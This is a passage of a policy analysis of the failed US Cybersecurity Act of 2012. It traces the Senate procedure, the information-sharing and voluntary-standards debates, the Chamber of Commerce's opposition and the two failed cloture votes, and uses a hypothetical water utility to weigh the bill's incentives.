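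McCain objected that the bill had skipped the committee meeting where senators would normally amend and approve it. The sponsors introduced it on February 14, and Reid put it on the Senate calendar the next day. The homeland security committee had approved an earlier version in 2010, but four of the committee's Republicans in 2012 had not been in the Senate when work on the legislation began in 2009. McCain spoke for seven Republicans, each the party's senior member on a committee, who had written to the Senate's leaders asking for the normal procedure.

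The sponsors answered that they had invited everyone to take part. Collins said that her staff had sent Johnson's office "draft after draft after draft". Rockefeller said the sponsors had removed language about a White House cyber office because of McCain's concerns. Lieberman promised that senators could offer amendments on the floor.

McCain was right that no committee had voted on the merged bill. A committee vote probably would not have stopped the bill, since Democrats and Lieberman held nine of the 17 seats and Collins was a sponsor. But it would have let opponents propose changes and record their votes before the bill reached the floor. The sponsors skipped that step, which gave senior Republicans a reason to oppose the bill that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, when the sponsors needed at least six Republican votes besides Collins's.

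### Information sharing without standards

Almost everyone supported some form of information sharing. Companies that detected an attack often hesitated to warn others, because doing so might break privacy or antitrust law or lead to a lawsuit. Napolitano said that DHS had sometimes received warnings late because a company's lawyers first had to decide whether it could report an intrusion. The government also had classified intelligence that companies could not normally see. Title VII of the February bill addressed both problems by authorizing companies to exchange threat data, protecting them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith, and setting up procedures for sharing classified information with companies that could protect it.

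The Chamber and the Republican leaders on the committees wanted Congress to pass such measures without Title I. They could point to a Defense Department pilot program that gave defense contractors classified signs of an attack to watch for. The administration moved the program to DHS in January 2012 and was extending it to other sectors. Ridge wondered whether those contractors would rather have this help or be regulated.

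With sharing, the NSA might learn which internet addresses a foreign group uses to break into water systems, and DHS would pass the list to Harrow, which would block the addresses. That could stop an attack at almost no cost. It would fail if the group switched to new addresses, if nobody at Harrow acted on the warning, or if Harrow was the first target. Defense contractors were also an unusually favorable test of sharing, because they had security staff and depended on a customer that cared about secrecy.

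Sharing information can make security cheaper, but it does not change who pays for a disaster. In the earlier example, a utility gained only $400,000 a year from a safeguard that cost $2 million. Even if better intelligence halved that cost, the utility would still not buy it. Charney said that information sharing was a tool that people had mistaken for a goal. Lewis told the committee that the government had spent 15 years proving that sharing and incentives were not enough.

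Rosenzweig wanted Congress to pass the information-sharing provisions first, see how well they worked, and consider regulation later. This was a better argument than the claim that sharing would be enough, because the two parts of the bill did not depend on each other and companies could have started exchanging warnings while the argument over standards continued. Napolitano had rejected a narrower bill at the February hearing, three weeks before Rosenzweig's critique appeared, saying that "now is not the time for half measures". The sponsors also had a tactical reason to keep the parts together, although they did not give it at the hearing. Once Congress had passed the provisions that business wanted, business would have less reason to accept the rest.

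### CISPA and the veto threat

The House chose to address only information sharing. On November 30, 2011, Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who chaired its Intelligence Committee, introduced the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) with 111 cosponsors. The bill required the Director of National Intelligence to set up procedures for giving threat intelligence to companies, and it let companies share threat information with one another and with the government. Participation was voluntary, and the bill set no security standards. The Chamber, the Business Roundtable, AT&T and IBM supported it. So did Microsoft, which had testified for the February bill and evidently saw no conflict between sharing and standards.

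Privacy groups fought CISPA because the information companies shared could include customers' communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the bill would create a cybersecurity exception to every privacy law, with no meaningful oversight. The bill allowed companies to send information straight to the NSA, and critics feared the government would use the data for purposes unrelated to cybersecurity. More than 840,000 people signed an online petition against the bill.

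Rogers and the committee's senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland, accepted several changes. They removed intellectual property theft as a ground for sharing information, a provision that had reminded critics of an unpopular online piracy bill Congress had recently dropped. They barred the government from demanding private data in return for intelligence, and let people sue it for breaking the limits on its use of the information it received. But those limits still allowed uses beyond cybersecurity, including national security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the amendments largely cosmetic.

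In April 2012, the White House budget office opposed the bill, and the president's advisers said they would recommend a veto. They objected that it lacked safeguards for privacy and confidentiality. Rogers and Ruppersberger replied that the administration mainly objected to the lack of infrastructure regulation, which was outside their committee's jurisdiction. If they were right, better privacy protections alone might not have persuaded Obama to sign the bill.

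The House passed CISPA on April 26 by 248 votes to 168, with Republicans voting 206 to 28 in favor and Democrats 140 to 42 against. The bill covered information sharing but set no security standards. The Senate sponsors insisted on both, and the White House was threatening to veto the House bill.

### SECURE IT and the privacy groups

The Senate Republicans' alternative was the SECURE IT Act, short for the Strengthening and Enhancing Cybersecurity by Using Research, Education, Information, and Technology Act. McCain had outlined it at the February hearing. It would encourage information sharing, update the criminal law on hacking, reform the rules for federal agencies' own networks, and focus federal research. In July, McCain, Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas and six other Republicans submitted it as a complete replacement for the sponsors' bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *Text of Amendments*.

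The sponsors' bill also dealt with information sharing, federal networks and research, as Collins had pointed out in February. The largest difference between the bills was Title I, but they also differed on the terms for sharing, and SECURE IT's terms brought the privacy groups into the Senate debate.

The ACLU had already told Lieberman that the February bill protected privacy better than any earlier cybersecurity proposal. The sponsors strengthened those protections in July, and on July 31, 25 organizations wrote to senators to defend them. They included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other opponents of CISPA. In the letter, published by the ACLU (2012), they called the July bill's Title VII "the privacy floor, and not the ceiling", and opposed any amendment that would substitute SECURE IT's sharing provisions or otherwise weaken four safeguards:

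- Companies had to send the information they shared with the government to civilian agencies.
- The government could not use it for general criminal prosecutions or for national security purposes unrelated to cybersecurity.
- Companies had to make reasonable efforts to protect personal information that was irrelevant to a threat.
- Independent audits and reports would check how the program worked, and people could sue the government for deliberate misconduct.

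The groups still disliked information sharing, but the House had already passed its bill and SECURE IT had been proposed in the Senate, so they defended the version that did the least harm to privacy. They did not endorse the July bill as a whole and said they held differing opinions on its other titles. The signers included the Competitive Enterprise Institute and TechFreedom, free-market groups with little sympathy for federal regulation.

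Their letter protected the sponsors from a public campaign like the one against CISPA, but it limited what the sponsors could concede to opponents. Republicans and business groups preferred SECURE IT's information-sharing terms, but accepting those terms to win votes for security standards would have turned the privacy groups against the bill.

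## The July 2012 rewrite as a voluntary program

The sponsors made their largest concession on Title I, the part of the bill that the Chamber most disliked. Lieberman introduced the revised bill on July 19 with Collins, Rockefeller, Feinstein and Carper. It replaced DHS's binding requirements with a voluntary program for owners. Collins told the Senate on July 25 that she still thought mandatory standards were a good idea. In a speech, Reid called the new version "not strong enough" but "a tremendous step forward" (Congressional Record, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2012).

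### The group around Kyl and Whitehouse

Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, led a group of eight senators looking for a bill both parties could accept. The others were the Republicans Roy Blunt, Daniel Coats and Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Barbara Mikulski, Richard Blumenthal and Christopher Coons. Collins credited the group with promoting the change to voluntary standards. She said a House Republican task force had also recommended incentives.

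Six former national security officials, including Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, made the change to a voluntary program easier to defend. In a letter of June 6, printed in the Congressional Record, they argued that some standards had to be "minimally required or promoted through the offer of positive incentives". Because the officials had written "or", senators could drop the mandate and still cite their support, although the officials also wrote in the letter that critical infrastructure "must be required" to meet appropriate standards.

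The group had already written a draft, dated May 30, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce attacked on June 8 in *Whitehouse-Kyl-Mikulski-Graham Cybersecurity Proposal*. According to the Chamber, owners would certify to DHS that they met "baseline performance goals" and receive liability protection in return. But where DHS and the Defense Department saw a national security need, an owner would have to submit an outside assessor's report, which the two departments could publish in some form. The Chamber objected that this was not voluntary, and it was right about the owners who would have to submit reports.

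The July bill still offered benefits to owners who became certified, but it dropped several features that the Chamber had singled out. It did not require owners to hire an outside assessor, and it let the government publicly recognize certified owners only with their approval. The May draft would have directed agencies to consider certificates when awarding contracts, while the July bill only ordered a study of the idea.

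These changes did not unite the two groups of senators. On July 17, *The Senate and Cybersecurity* (Rubin, 2012), a post for a technology industry association, had listed the Kyl-Whitehouse proposal as a third option beside the sponsors' bill and SECURE IT. The proposal was still a separate amendment on July 30, when Rosenzweig (2012) warned in *Cybersecurity Legislation* that it raised many of the same problems as the July bill. Although the sponsors had given up the mandate, Collins was still their only Republican cosponsor.

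### The council and the practices

Title I of the July bill moved the main decisions from DHS to a new National Cybersecurity Council. The Secretary of Homeland Security would chair it, and the president would appoint members from the Commerce, Defense and Justice Departments, the intelligence agencies, and the agencies responsible for each sector. This partly addressed the concerns of McCain, who distrusted DHS and wanted a larger role for the NSA and the military. The president could let the chair act alone if the Council fell behind or a cyber threat was imminent. But the chair would have only the Council's powers, which did not include ordering owners to adopt security measures.

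The Council would first choose an agency to assess the risks to every sector within 180 days and then study the sectors one by one, starting with those at greatest risk. Owners could decline to take part. The Council would then identify categories of "critical cyber infrastructure" and the owners within them, using nearly the same tests as the February bill. The July bill dropped the qualifying phrases that had worried Baker, so an interruption of water or power would count if it could cause "a mass casualty event" or "mass evacuations", even if the number of deaths was not extraordinary or the evacuees were not away for long. The sponsors could more easily defend a broader definition now that it imposed fewer duties. Congress would receive 60 days' notice before each category took effect.

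The July bill replaced the February bill's performance requirements with "voluntary outcome-based cybersecurity practices". Each sector coordinating council had 180 days from enactment to propose practices that would address the risks the government had found. The National Cybersecurity Council then had until the end of the first year to adopt adequate proposals and amend or add to inadequate ones. If a sector proposed nothing, the Council would write the practices itself. As in the February bill, the government made the final decision on industry's proposals.

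This schedule was flawed because industry's proposals had to address the risks in the government's assessment, but the first assessment was due the same day as the proposals, and the detailed studies of each sector had no deadline. DHS's record gave little reason to expect it to finish early. Rosenzweig noted that by the end of 2011 no chemical plant had completed the approval process in the program Congress authorized in 2006. Even so, the July program could probably have started much sooner than the eight to ten years Baker had predicted for the mandatory one, because much of that time would have gone to court appeals and to suing companies that resisted.

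The sponsors also narrowed the protection for commercial information technology. No practice could require a specific product or dictate a product's design, but the sponsors dropped the February bill's restrictions on regulating services and on telling owners to avoid a product. It would therefore have been safer for the Council to adopt a practice that let only authenticated users send commands to Harrow Water's pumps, even if Harrow's controllers could not meet it. Rosenzweig still objected that software makers had escaped responsibility, and compared this to making a car's owner, not its manufacturer, fix the car's flaws.

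### Certification and what it was worth

An owner that wanted to join would choose its own measures for meeting the practices. It would then either certify in writing, under penalty of perjury, that the measures worked, or submit an assessment by an accredited third party. The Council would have to certify any owner that did either. The February bill had required new proof every year, but a certificate under the July bill had no expiry date.

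The Council could inspect certified owners afterwards if it had a reasonable suspicion or some other risk-based ground. If it found a fault, it would notify the owner and help correct it. If the owner failed to act promptly, the Council would revoke the certificate and list the measures needed to correct the fault. The program had no fines, and apart from prosecution for a knowingly false certificate, the heaviest penalty was losing the benefits of membership.

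Smaller owners could also apply, under criteria the Council would set. The water system of a town of 30,000, which the February bill would have left out, could have joined and received the same benefits.

The main benefit of certification was protection from punitive damages, which the February bill had also offered. Certified owners would also get faster security clearances for their staff, priority for technical help, and threat information in real time where practicable. Rosenzweig, commenting on the July bill for the Heritage Foundation, argued that the government should not withhold threat information from a critical company for declining to join. But the bill required the Council to develop procedures for informing all owners of threats, so a company outside the program would probably still have received warnings, though slower or less detailed ones.

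Rosenzweig also thought the protection from punitive damages was far too weak, because a company that made any reasonable effort would almost certainly escape such damages anyway. Suppose the safeguard Harrow needs costs $1.6 million a year more than it saves, leaving lawsuits aside. Suppose also that without it, Harrow has a 2 percent chance each year of a successful attack, and that one successful attack in ten leads to $200 million in punitive damages. Those awards would cost Harrow an average of $400,000 a year. Joining the program would remove that cost, but it would offset only a quarter of the $1.6 million. To offset all of it, at least four successful attacks in ten would have to lead to such an award.

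The other benefits are harder to value in dollars, and some owners would have valued them more than Harrow. But on July 31, Whitehouse told the U.S. Senate that gas, electric and water utilities had decided against an encryption system that would have shielded substations and pipeline compressors from attack, because it cost about $500 per vulnerable device. He meant this as evidence that the market was failing, but it is also a reason to doubt that many utilities would have joined a program whose main reward was protection from damages that were unlikely to be awarded.

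| | February bill | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DHS designates systems and adopts requirements, using industry's proposals if they satisfy the law | A council of agencies, chaired by DHS, identifies categories and adopts practices, starting from industry's proposals |
| What binds | Owners must meet the requirements and report significant incidents | Owners must report significant incidents; the practices bind only if an existing regulator adopts them |
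| How it is checked | Every owner certifies itself or submits an outside assessment each year; DHS can inspect | Owners who apply certify themselves under penalty of perjury or submit a third-party assessment; the Council can inspect them |
| What follows a failure | A civil penalty if the owner does not fix the problem in time | Loss of the certificate |
| What the owner gains | No punitive damages | No punitive damages, faster clearances, priority technical help, real-time threat information and, if the owner agrees, public recognition |

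Under the July bill, Harrow has no duty to secure its pumps. If it stays out of the program and an intruder wrecks the pumps, it must report the attack but owes no penalty for its poor security. In the lawsuit described earlier, it would then face the full $500 million. If it joins and follows the practices, it has the same protection as under the February bill and would owe $300 million. The July bill also left existing state cybersecurity rules alone, whereas the February bill would have preempted some of them, so Harrow's state could still have required it to secure the pumps.

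### Whether it was voluntary

The July bill imposed one mandatory duty on owners of critical cyber infrastructure. Section 102(b)(4) required the Council to set up procedures under which each owner "shall report significant cyber incidents". This time the sponsors defined the term to cover the theft of data essential to operating the infrastructure, the defeat of a control essential to its security or operation, and any attempt that would have had either result if successful. The definition addressed Ridge's complaint that the duty was vague, but not the complaint that officials would receive too many reports. If an intruder tries a thousand passwords on Harrow's pump controls and then gives up, Harrow arguably must report the attempt.

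Title I set no penalty for failing to report, but section 106 preserved the Secretary's ability to use the required information in "enforcement proceedings". That phrase made more sense in a mandatory bill, and it gave company lawyers some reason to wonder what the government might enforce.

Most of the argument was about section 103(g), which said that an agency that already regulated the security of critical infrastructure "may adopt the cybersecurity practices as mandatory requirements". An agency that had not done so within a year of enactment would have had to tell Congress why, and say whether the infrastructure it oversaw was secure enough. Under section 107, the Council would also have reported every year on whether regulators were "adequately adopting and enforcing" the practices and whether Congress needed to provide more authority.

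Rosenzweig asked why agencies should have to justify a decision not to regulate, when they normally have to justify a decision to regulate. This was the best argument against calling the program "voluntary", and the bill's deadlines strengthened it. The Council had a year to adopt the practices, and any regulator that had not made them mandatory by the end of that year had to report its reasons to Congress. If the Council used all its time, nearly every regulator would have owed a report at once. The reports might then have become a formality, but the sponsors had still written the bill as if mandatory adoption were the normal outcome.

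Section 103(g) of the July bill gave regulators no authority beyond what they had under other laws, and section 105 ruled out new authority to set standards. Any agency that could have made the practices mandatory under the bill could have imposed similar rules without it. *Rockefeller 'Baffled' by Chamber Opposition to Cybersecurity Bill*, in the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable, was therefore wrong to report that the bill gave agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission the authority to mandate the standards.

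On July 27, the Business Roundtable gave conflicting accounts of whether the revised bill created new regulatory authorities. In the post *Working toward effective cybersecurity*, Gasster (2012) conceded that the bill "does not create new regulatory authorities" but warned that its standards could become mandatory. The post introduced a letter to Senate leaders in which the Business Roundtable's Ajay Banga objected that the bill assigned "broad new regulatory authorities" to existing agencies and, in sectors without a regulator, to the sector coordinating councils. Gasster's account of the bill's authorities was accurate. The coordinating councils were industry's own bodies, and the bill let them propose practices but not enforce them.

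Whether the practices would have stayed voluntary depended on the sector. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already regulated bulk electricity. The bill would have given it a set of practices endorsed by the government, and it could have expected questions from Congress if it did nothing with them. A large power company could therefore reasonably expect more regulation. A water system like Harrow had less to fear because its sector faced no comparable rules. The practices would have remained optional for Harrow unless the Environmental Protection Agency could find the authority to require them in an older drinking water law. The bill thus put the most pressure on sectors that already had regulators, even though the lack of rules in other sectors had prompted it.

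The sponsors and their critics agreed that the threat of lawsuits would also push companies to adopt the standards. Lieberman told the Senate that the standards would create inducements, "maybe even pressure", for chief executives to adopt them, because a company that ignored them and then suffered an attack would face "enormous, probably a corporation-ending, liability". Rosenzweig also expected the standards to become the basis for suits against companies that had not adopted them, and he counted this against the bill. If Harrow stayed out and was sued, the plaintiffs could show a jury the practices that the government had approved for water systems and ask why Harrow had not followed them. But plaintiffs could use a well-known standard written entirely by industry in much the same way, so this objection applies to almost any published standard.

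Opponents also doubted that the program would stay voluntary. The Chamber called it a "springboard" to federal regulation, the Jackson Free Press reported. According to Rosenzweig, Lieberman had already said that Congress would compel industries that did not adopt the standards. That would have required another statute. Whitehouse answered that companies could refuse to join if a standard was unreasonable, which would be a check on the people who set the standards. His answer worked for Harrow, but not for a power company whose regulator might make the same standard compulsory.

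The certification program was legally voluntary, but the July bill as a whole was not entirely so. The sponsors could have removed the strongest objection by deleting the reports that section 103(g) required from regulators, which would have left every agency with the powers it already had. The sponsors would have given up little, and the deletion would have shown how much of the opposition depended on the clause.

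### The Chamber's letter and the sponsors' reply

In the last full week of July, the Chamber wrote to senators urging them to vote against opening debate on the bill. According to Martinez, a reporter for the Washington newspaper *The Hill*, one of the Chamber's main claims was that the bill would stop the NSA and the Defense Department from receiving threat information directly from companies that ran critical infrastructure. A Chamber spokesman told *Broadcasting & Cable* that the group's other chief concerns included "the mandatory nature of the program" and its third-party auditors.

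Rockefeller, Lieberman, Collins and Feinstein replied on July 27 in a letter to the Chamber's president, Thomas Donohue, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*. They wrote that they were "baffled" by the Chamber's opposition to a voluntary approach that it had championed. They cited a March 2011 white paper in which the Chamber and other industry groups had called for incentives to "motivate companies to voluntarily adopt additional security practices".

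The sponsors' quotation was awkward for the Chamber, but the Chamber had not quite contradicted itself. The quoted sentence asked for incentives, not for a government council to decide which practices deserved them. Matthew Eggers, the Chamber's senior director for national security, made this distinction in a blog post the following Monday. He wrote that Congress should offer companies real rewards if it wanted better security for the public good, and he called the bill's incentives "a thinly veiled way to regulate" companies.

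The sponsors answered the charge that the bill would cut off the NSA by pointing to section 707(a)(4), which they said let companies keep sending information directly to the agency. The letter did not address whether companies that did so would have the bill's new legal protections, which mattered to a business deciding where to send a warning. Promising those protections would have put the privacy groups' support at risk.

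The sponsors seem to have assumed that the Chamber objected to the mandate and would support the bill without it, but the Chamber's own proposals suggest otherwise. In June it had responded to the Kyl-Whitehouse draft by asking senators to combine SECURE IT with CISPA, neither of which set security standards, and it still wanted this in July. Cisco, Oracle and CA Technologies did support the revised bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lawmakers unload on Chamber of Commerce as US Senate readies cybersecurity bill*, though they sold technology that the bill largely left alone. One Fortune 100 company told the Senate Commerce Committee that in general it was "not opposed to a truly voluntary program".

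Lieberman, Feinstein and Coons met the Chamber's representatives on the day of the letter and went through the information-sharing provisions page by page. Coons said afterwards that industry groups were still asking how the standards would be set and how much liability protection companies would get. Two days earlier, Rockefeller had told the Senate how the standards might be set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, would bring companies together to work out the practices, and DHS might then approve them. Rockefeller thought companies could work with NIST because it had no power to regulate them.

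## The two failed votes and their explanations

On July 26, 2012, the Senate voted 84 to 11 to open debate on the July bill. The Chamber had asked senators to vote no, but 34 of the 43 Republicans who voted said yes, including McCain and the party's leader, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky. According to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2012), the 11 opponents were nine Republicans and Montana's two Democrats, Max Baucus and Jon Tester.

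Lieberman took the result to mean that an overwhelming majority wanted cybersecurity legislation. He may have been right, but voting yes did not commit a senator to his bill. Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, voted yes and then said she could not support the bill in its current form. Companies in her state had told her that it would duplicate security systems they already used. She also distrusted DHS and thought it "absurd" to withhold threat information from companies that stayed out of the program. Republicans and the Heritage Foundation had been making much the same complaints.

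### The fight over amendments

Senators in both parties expected to change the bill on the floor. In February, Reid had promised them "a thorough and open debate" with amendments. On Monday, July 30, he asked the Senate to limit itself to debate only until 2:15 the next afternoon, and nobody objected.

On Tuesday morning, McConnell said he hoped to offer an amendment to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law. New coverage of preventive care for women, including contraception, was due to start the next day. Reid asked whether the official reporter could record "the big smile on my face" and said contraception had nothing to do with shutting down power grids, according to the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Obamacare* (2012).

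Democrats then used much of that morning's cybersecurity debate to defend the health law. Richard Durbin of Illinois told the Senate that McConnell would not let the bill go forward without a vote on repeal. McConnell had said only that the vote was "a good idea" and that he would ask for it again. Charles Schumer of New York thought McConnell had made the request knowing it would stop the bill.

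Other senators had filed amendments that had little to do with cybersecurity. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, listed one from Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, to ban abortion in Washington, D.C., after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and one from Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, to ban high-capacity ammunition clips. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, was trying for the fourth time to get a vote on an energy efficiency plan.

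Later on Tuesday, Reid filed a motion to end debate and blocked further amendments by "filling the amendment tree". The Senate lets only a limited number of amendments be pending at once, and the majority leader has the right to speak first, so he can take every place himself. Reid offered a substitute text from the sponsors and an amendment from Al Franken of Minnesota that would have removed two information-sharing provisions. He filled the other places with changes to dates. One would have cut a deadline from 180 days to 170, and the next would have cut it to 160. Another would have brought the act into force three days after enactment, and two more would have changed that to two days and then one.

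Reid told the Senate that Republicans had been stalling since Thursday and that he would still be "happy to work on an agreement to consider relevant amendments", according to the Congressional Record (2012). McConnell replied on August 2 that Reid had filled the amendment tree and moved to end debate 65 times, while the previous six leaders had done so 40 times combined. By McConnell's count, 29 Democrats had filed 74 amendments to the bill, and the Senate had not voted on any amendment from either party.

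Reid was willing to hold votes on an agreed list of amendments, while McConnell wanted senators to choose their own. Reid had some reason to insist on a list, since an open process could have meant votes on guns and abortion as well as health care. But a vote on repeal would have taken little time. Reid himself pointed out, according to Roll Call's *Harry Reid Rejects Another Health Care Vote* (2012), that the Senate had already rejected a similar amendment to an aviation bill, and Tom Harkin of Iowa said that Democrats had the votes to do it again. Reid's refusal spared Democrats an awkward vote three months before an election, but it also gave Republicans a reason unrelated to the bill's contents to oppose ending debate.

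### The Chamber's letter and the vote of August 2

The Chamber wrote to every senator on the same Tuesday. Rockefeller's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee later quoted the letter in the committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from "Fortune 500" Companies* (2013). The Chamber "strongly" opposed the bill, argued that the sponsors were wrong to call the standards voluntary, and predicted that the bill would create "an adversarial relationship" between government and business. It also warned that it might count votes on the bill in *How They Voted*, its annual scorecard of members of Congress.

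A low score from the Chamber could embarrass a Republican who campaigned as a friend of business. But the Chamber said only that it might count the vote, whereas Heritage Action had announced a week earlier that it would. Because both groups were putting pressure on Republicans, it is hard to say how much difference the Chamber's warning made.

Negotiations continued while the letter circulated. Whitehouse thought senators were "tantalizingly close" to a compromise, but McConnell told reporters that a bill was still several weeks away, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Reid Invokes Cloture As Cybersecurity Bill Prospects Dim*. On August 2, shortly before the vote, McCain said many senators had tentatively agreed on changes. He expected the motion to end debate to fail and hoped the leaders would let the talks continue.

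Reid answered that he had been hearing for three years that a deal was nearly finished. In the Congressional Record (2012), he accused Republicans of "running like scared cats" because the Chamber opposed the bill, and suggested that McConnell hold a conference call with the Chamber to find out what it wanted.

The motion to end debate failed 52 to 46, eight votes short of the 60 it needed. Five Republicans voted yes: Collins, Olympia Snowe, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, and Richard Lugar and Daniel Coats of Indiana. Six Democrats voted no, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012): Baucus, Tester, Mark Pryor, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden of Oregon, and Reid.

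Reid voted with the opponents as a tactic, because only a senator on the winning side can ask the Senate to reconsider a vote, and he did so at once. Rosenzweig guessed this the same day and noted that the opposition was really one vote smaller. The National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012 Fails in Senate* (2012) gave the count as 42 to 46, which would put the opponents in the majority, but the U.S. Senate's table of votes confirms that it was 52 to 46.

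The White House blamed "an overwhelming majority of Senate Republicans" in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* (2012). Forty of the 45 Republicans who voted had opposed ending debate, though 29 of those 40 had voted a week earlier to begin it. Their two votes may have been consistent, because a senator could want to debate the bill and still refuse to end debate before the Senate had voted on any amendment.

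The White House did not mention the Democrats who had voted no. If they had all voted yes, the sponsors would have had 58 votes and needed only two more Republicans. Three of the Republicans who voted no, Kyl, Graham and Blunt, had spent weeks with Whitehouse looking for a compromise.

### The second vote

Two weeks later, on August 15, a malicious program called Shamoon erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and replaced the files with images of burning American flags. In September and October, attackers flooded the websites of at least nine large American banks with traffic, blocking each bank's customers for a day or two before moving on to the next. Lieberman told the Senate that intelligence officials he respected suspected Iran of the bank attacks.

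In an October speech in New York, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause "physical destruction and loss of life". He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate a city's water, or shut down power across large parts of the country. The recent attacks had done nothing like that. Shamoon wiped office computers, and Feinstein acknowledged that attackers had disrupted the banking system without destroying it. But the Aramco attack showed that someone was willing to wreck a large energy company's computers as well as spy on them.

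Committee staff from both parties kept negotiating after August without reaching an agreement. Reid brought the bill back on November 14, eight days after voters reelected Obama. Congress was in a lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when departing members still vote. The Senate set aside an hour for debate.

Lieberman announced that Reid would now allow "a finite number" of amendments. He added that the Senate would still have to negotiate the final text with the Republican-controlled House, so opponents would get another chance to change it. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, a sponsor of SECURE IT, replied that Reid had promised an open process before and then filled all the available amendment slots himself, which kept other senators from offering amendments.

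Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, objected mainly to DHS. He said the department had spent nearly $500 million on its program for chemical plants and after five years had only just begun to approve security plans for more than 4,000 sites. That was a good reason to doubt DHS, though the July bill had moved the main decisions to a council of several agencies.

The Chamber sent senators another letter that day and repeated its warning about the scorecard. It thought a lame-duck session was the wrong time for such a complex bill and complained that Congress had no official cost estimate. It also objected to a "Marketplace Information" provision, which it expected to "name-and-shame" companies by making them disclose attacks. Its weakest claim was that the new council would give agencies "overwhelming authority" over how businesses protected their computers. The program was voluntary and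 gave regulators no new powers.

Just before the vote, McCain said he believed the bill could move forward if the Senate voted on about five amendments. Lieberman answered that five was "well within the term 'finite'" and that he was sure Reid would agree. McCain then voted no, and the motion failed again, 51 to 47.

| | August 2 | November 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 52 to 46 | 51 to 47 |
| Republicans in favor | Brown, Coats, Collins, Lugar, Snowe | Brown, Collins, Lugar, Snowe |
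| Democrats against | Baucus, Merkley, Pryor, Tester, Wyden, and Reid as a tactic | Baucus, Merkley, Pryor, Tester, Wyden |
| Absent | Kirk, Rubio | Inouye, Kirk |

Coats switched from yes in August to no in November. Marco Rubio of Florida, absent in August, voted no, and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, who had voted yes in August, was away. Apart from Reid, no senator switched from no to yes, so the attacks, Panetta's warning and the offer of amendments had not won anyone over.

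### How far the Chamber spoke for business

Democrats blamed the Chamber more than anyone else. The sponsors had asked it to suggest specific wording at the July 27 meeting, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Feinstein recalled several meetings at which the Chamber's main complaint about the information-sharing provisions was that they gave companies too little protection from lawsuits. She asked it to send better language, but it never did. In November the Chamber was still telling senators that those protections needed to be "clarified and strengthened".

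Lobbying spending figures would not settle how much influence the Chamber had. Federal law requires lobbying organizations to report their total spending each quarter and list the issues they worked on. They do not have to divide the total among bills or name the senators they met, so the Chamber's reports cannot show what it spent against this bill. Even an exact figure would not prove that the money changed any votes, because lobbyists also help lawmakers who already agree with them.

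Senators' public statements are better evidence. Chambliss told the Senate in November that the business community did not support the bill "for all the right reasons", and that businesses were the ones who would have to comply with it. Kay Bailey Hutchison, another sponsor of SECURE IT, had the Chamber's letter printed in the record and named eight other trade groups that endorsed her bill, including the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute. These senators clearly cared what business thought. But they had been promoting a bill without security standards for months, so the Chamber may have strengthened their position rather than created it.

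Fear of the scorecard cannot be the whole explanation either, because Kyl and Hutchison voted no both times even though they were retiring from the Senate.

Rockefeller wanted to know whether large companies were as hostile to the bill as the Chamber was. On September 19 he wrote to the chief executives of the Fortune 500 companies. He asked how they had developed their security practices and what part the government had played. He also asked what concerns they had about a voluntary program, government risk assessments, and a process for identifying the most critical infrastructure.

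About 300 companies had replied by late January 2013, when the committee's majority staff summarized the answers. More than 80 of the 100 largest companies responded, so at most about 55 percent of the other 400 did. The staff found that very few companies opposed the bill outright, and that only some of those said they agreed with the Chamber. Many companies supported a voluntary program as long as it did not become mandatory.

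Companies' most common worry was that the government would write an inflexible, "one-size-fits-all" set of practices. Banks and electric companies also worried about disrupting relations with their existing regulators. Many companies said they relied on guidance from NIST. Nearly all of those that answered in detail wanted more information sharing, although Rockefeller had not asked about it.

The summary has weaknesses as evidence. The staff worked for one of the bill's sponsors, chose which anonymous replies to quote, and gave no numbers for "many" or "very few". Companies had little to gain by telling a committee chairman that they disliked his bill. They also answered after the August vote, so their replies could not have affected it.

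The wording of Rockefeller's questions also mattered. He asked about practices "for companies to adopt as they so choose", and one global financial company endorsed them in the same words. He did not ask about section 103(g), which encouraged existing regulators to make the practices mandatory. A company could sincerely support the program he described and still share the Chamber's objection to that clause.

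The replies suggest that many large companies were more willing than the Chamber to work with the government on standards, but they do not show that those companies wanted the Senate to pass the July bill. The chief executives in the Business Roundtable had acknowledged in July that the revised bill was more collaborative, as Gasster wrote, but they still had concerns and preferred SECURE IT's provisions on information sharing.

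### Who else was to blame

Baker (2012) had supported the February bill, but in *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?*, written the day after the August vote, he divided the blame among the Chamber, privacy groups, McCain and Obama. He added that it is hard to pass legislation in an election year. He accused the Chamber of having "simply pocketed the concessions and kept campaigning against the bill", which fits Feinstein's account of the meetings.

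Baker was explaining both why the July bill did not get 60 votes and why Congress did not pass even the parts that nearly everyone supported. He estimated that the administration, most Senate Republicans, the sponsors and a bipartisan majority of the House had all endorsed about two-thirds of the bill's basic ideas. The privacy groups and the White House contributed more to the second failure than to the first.

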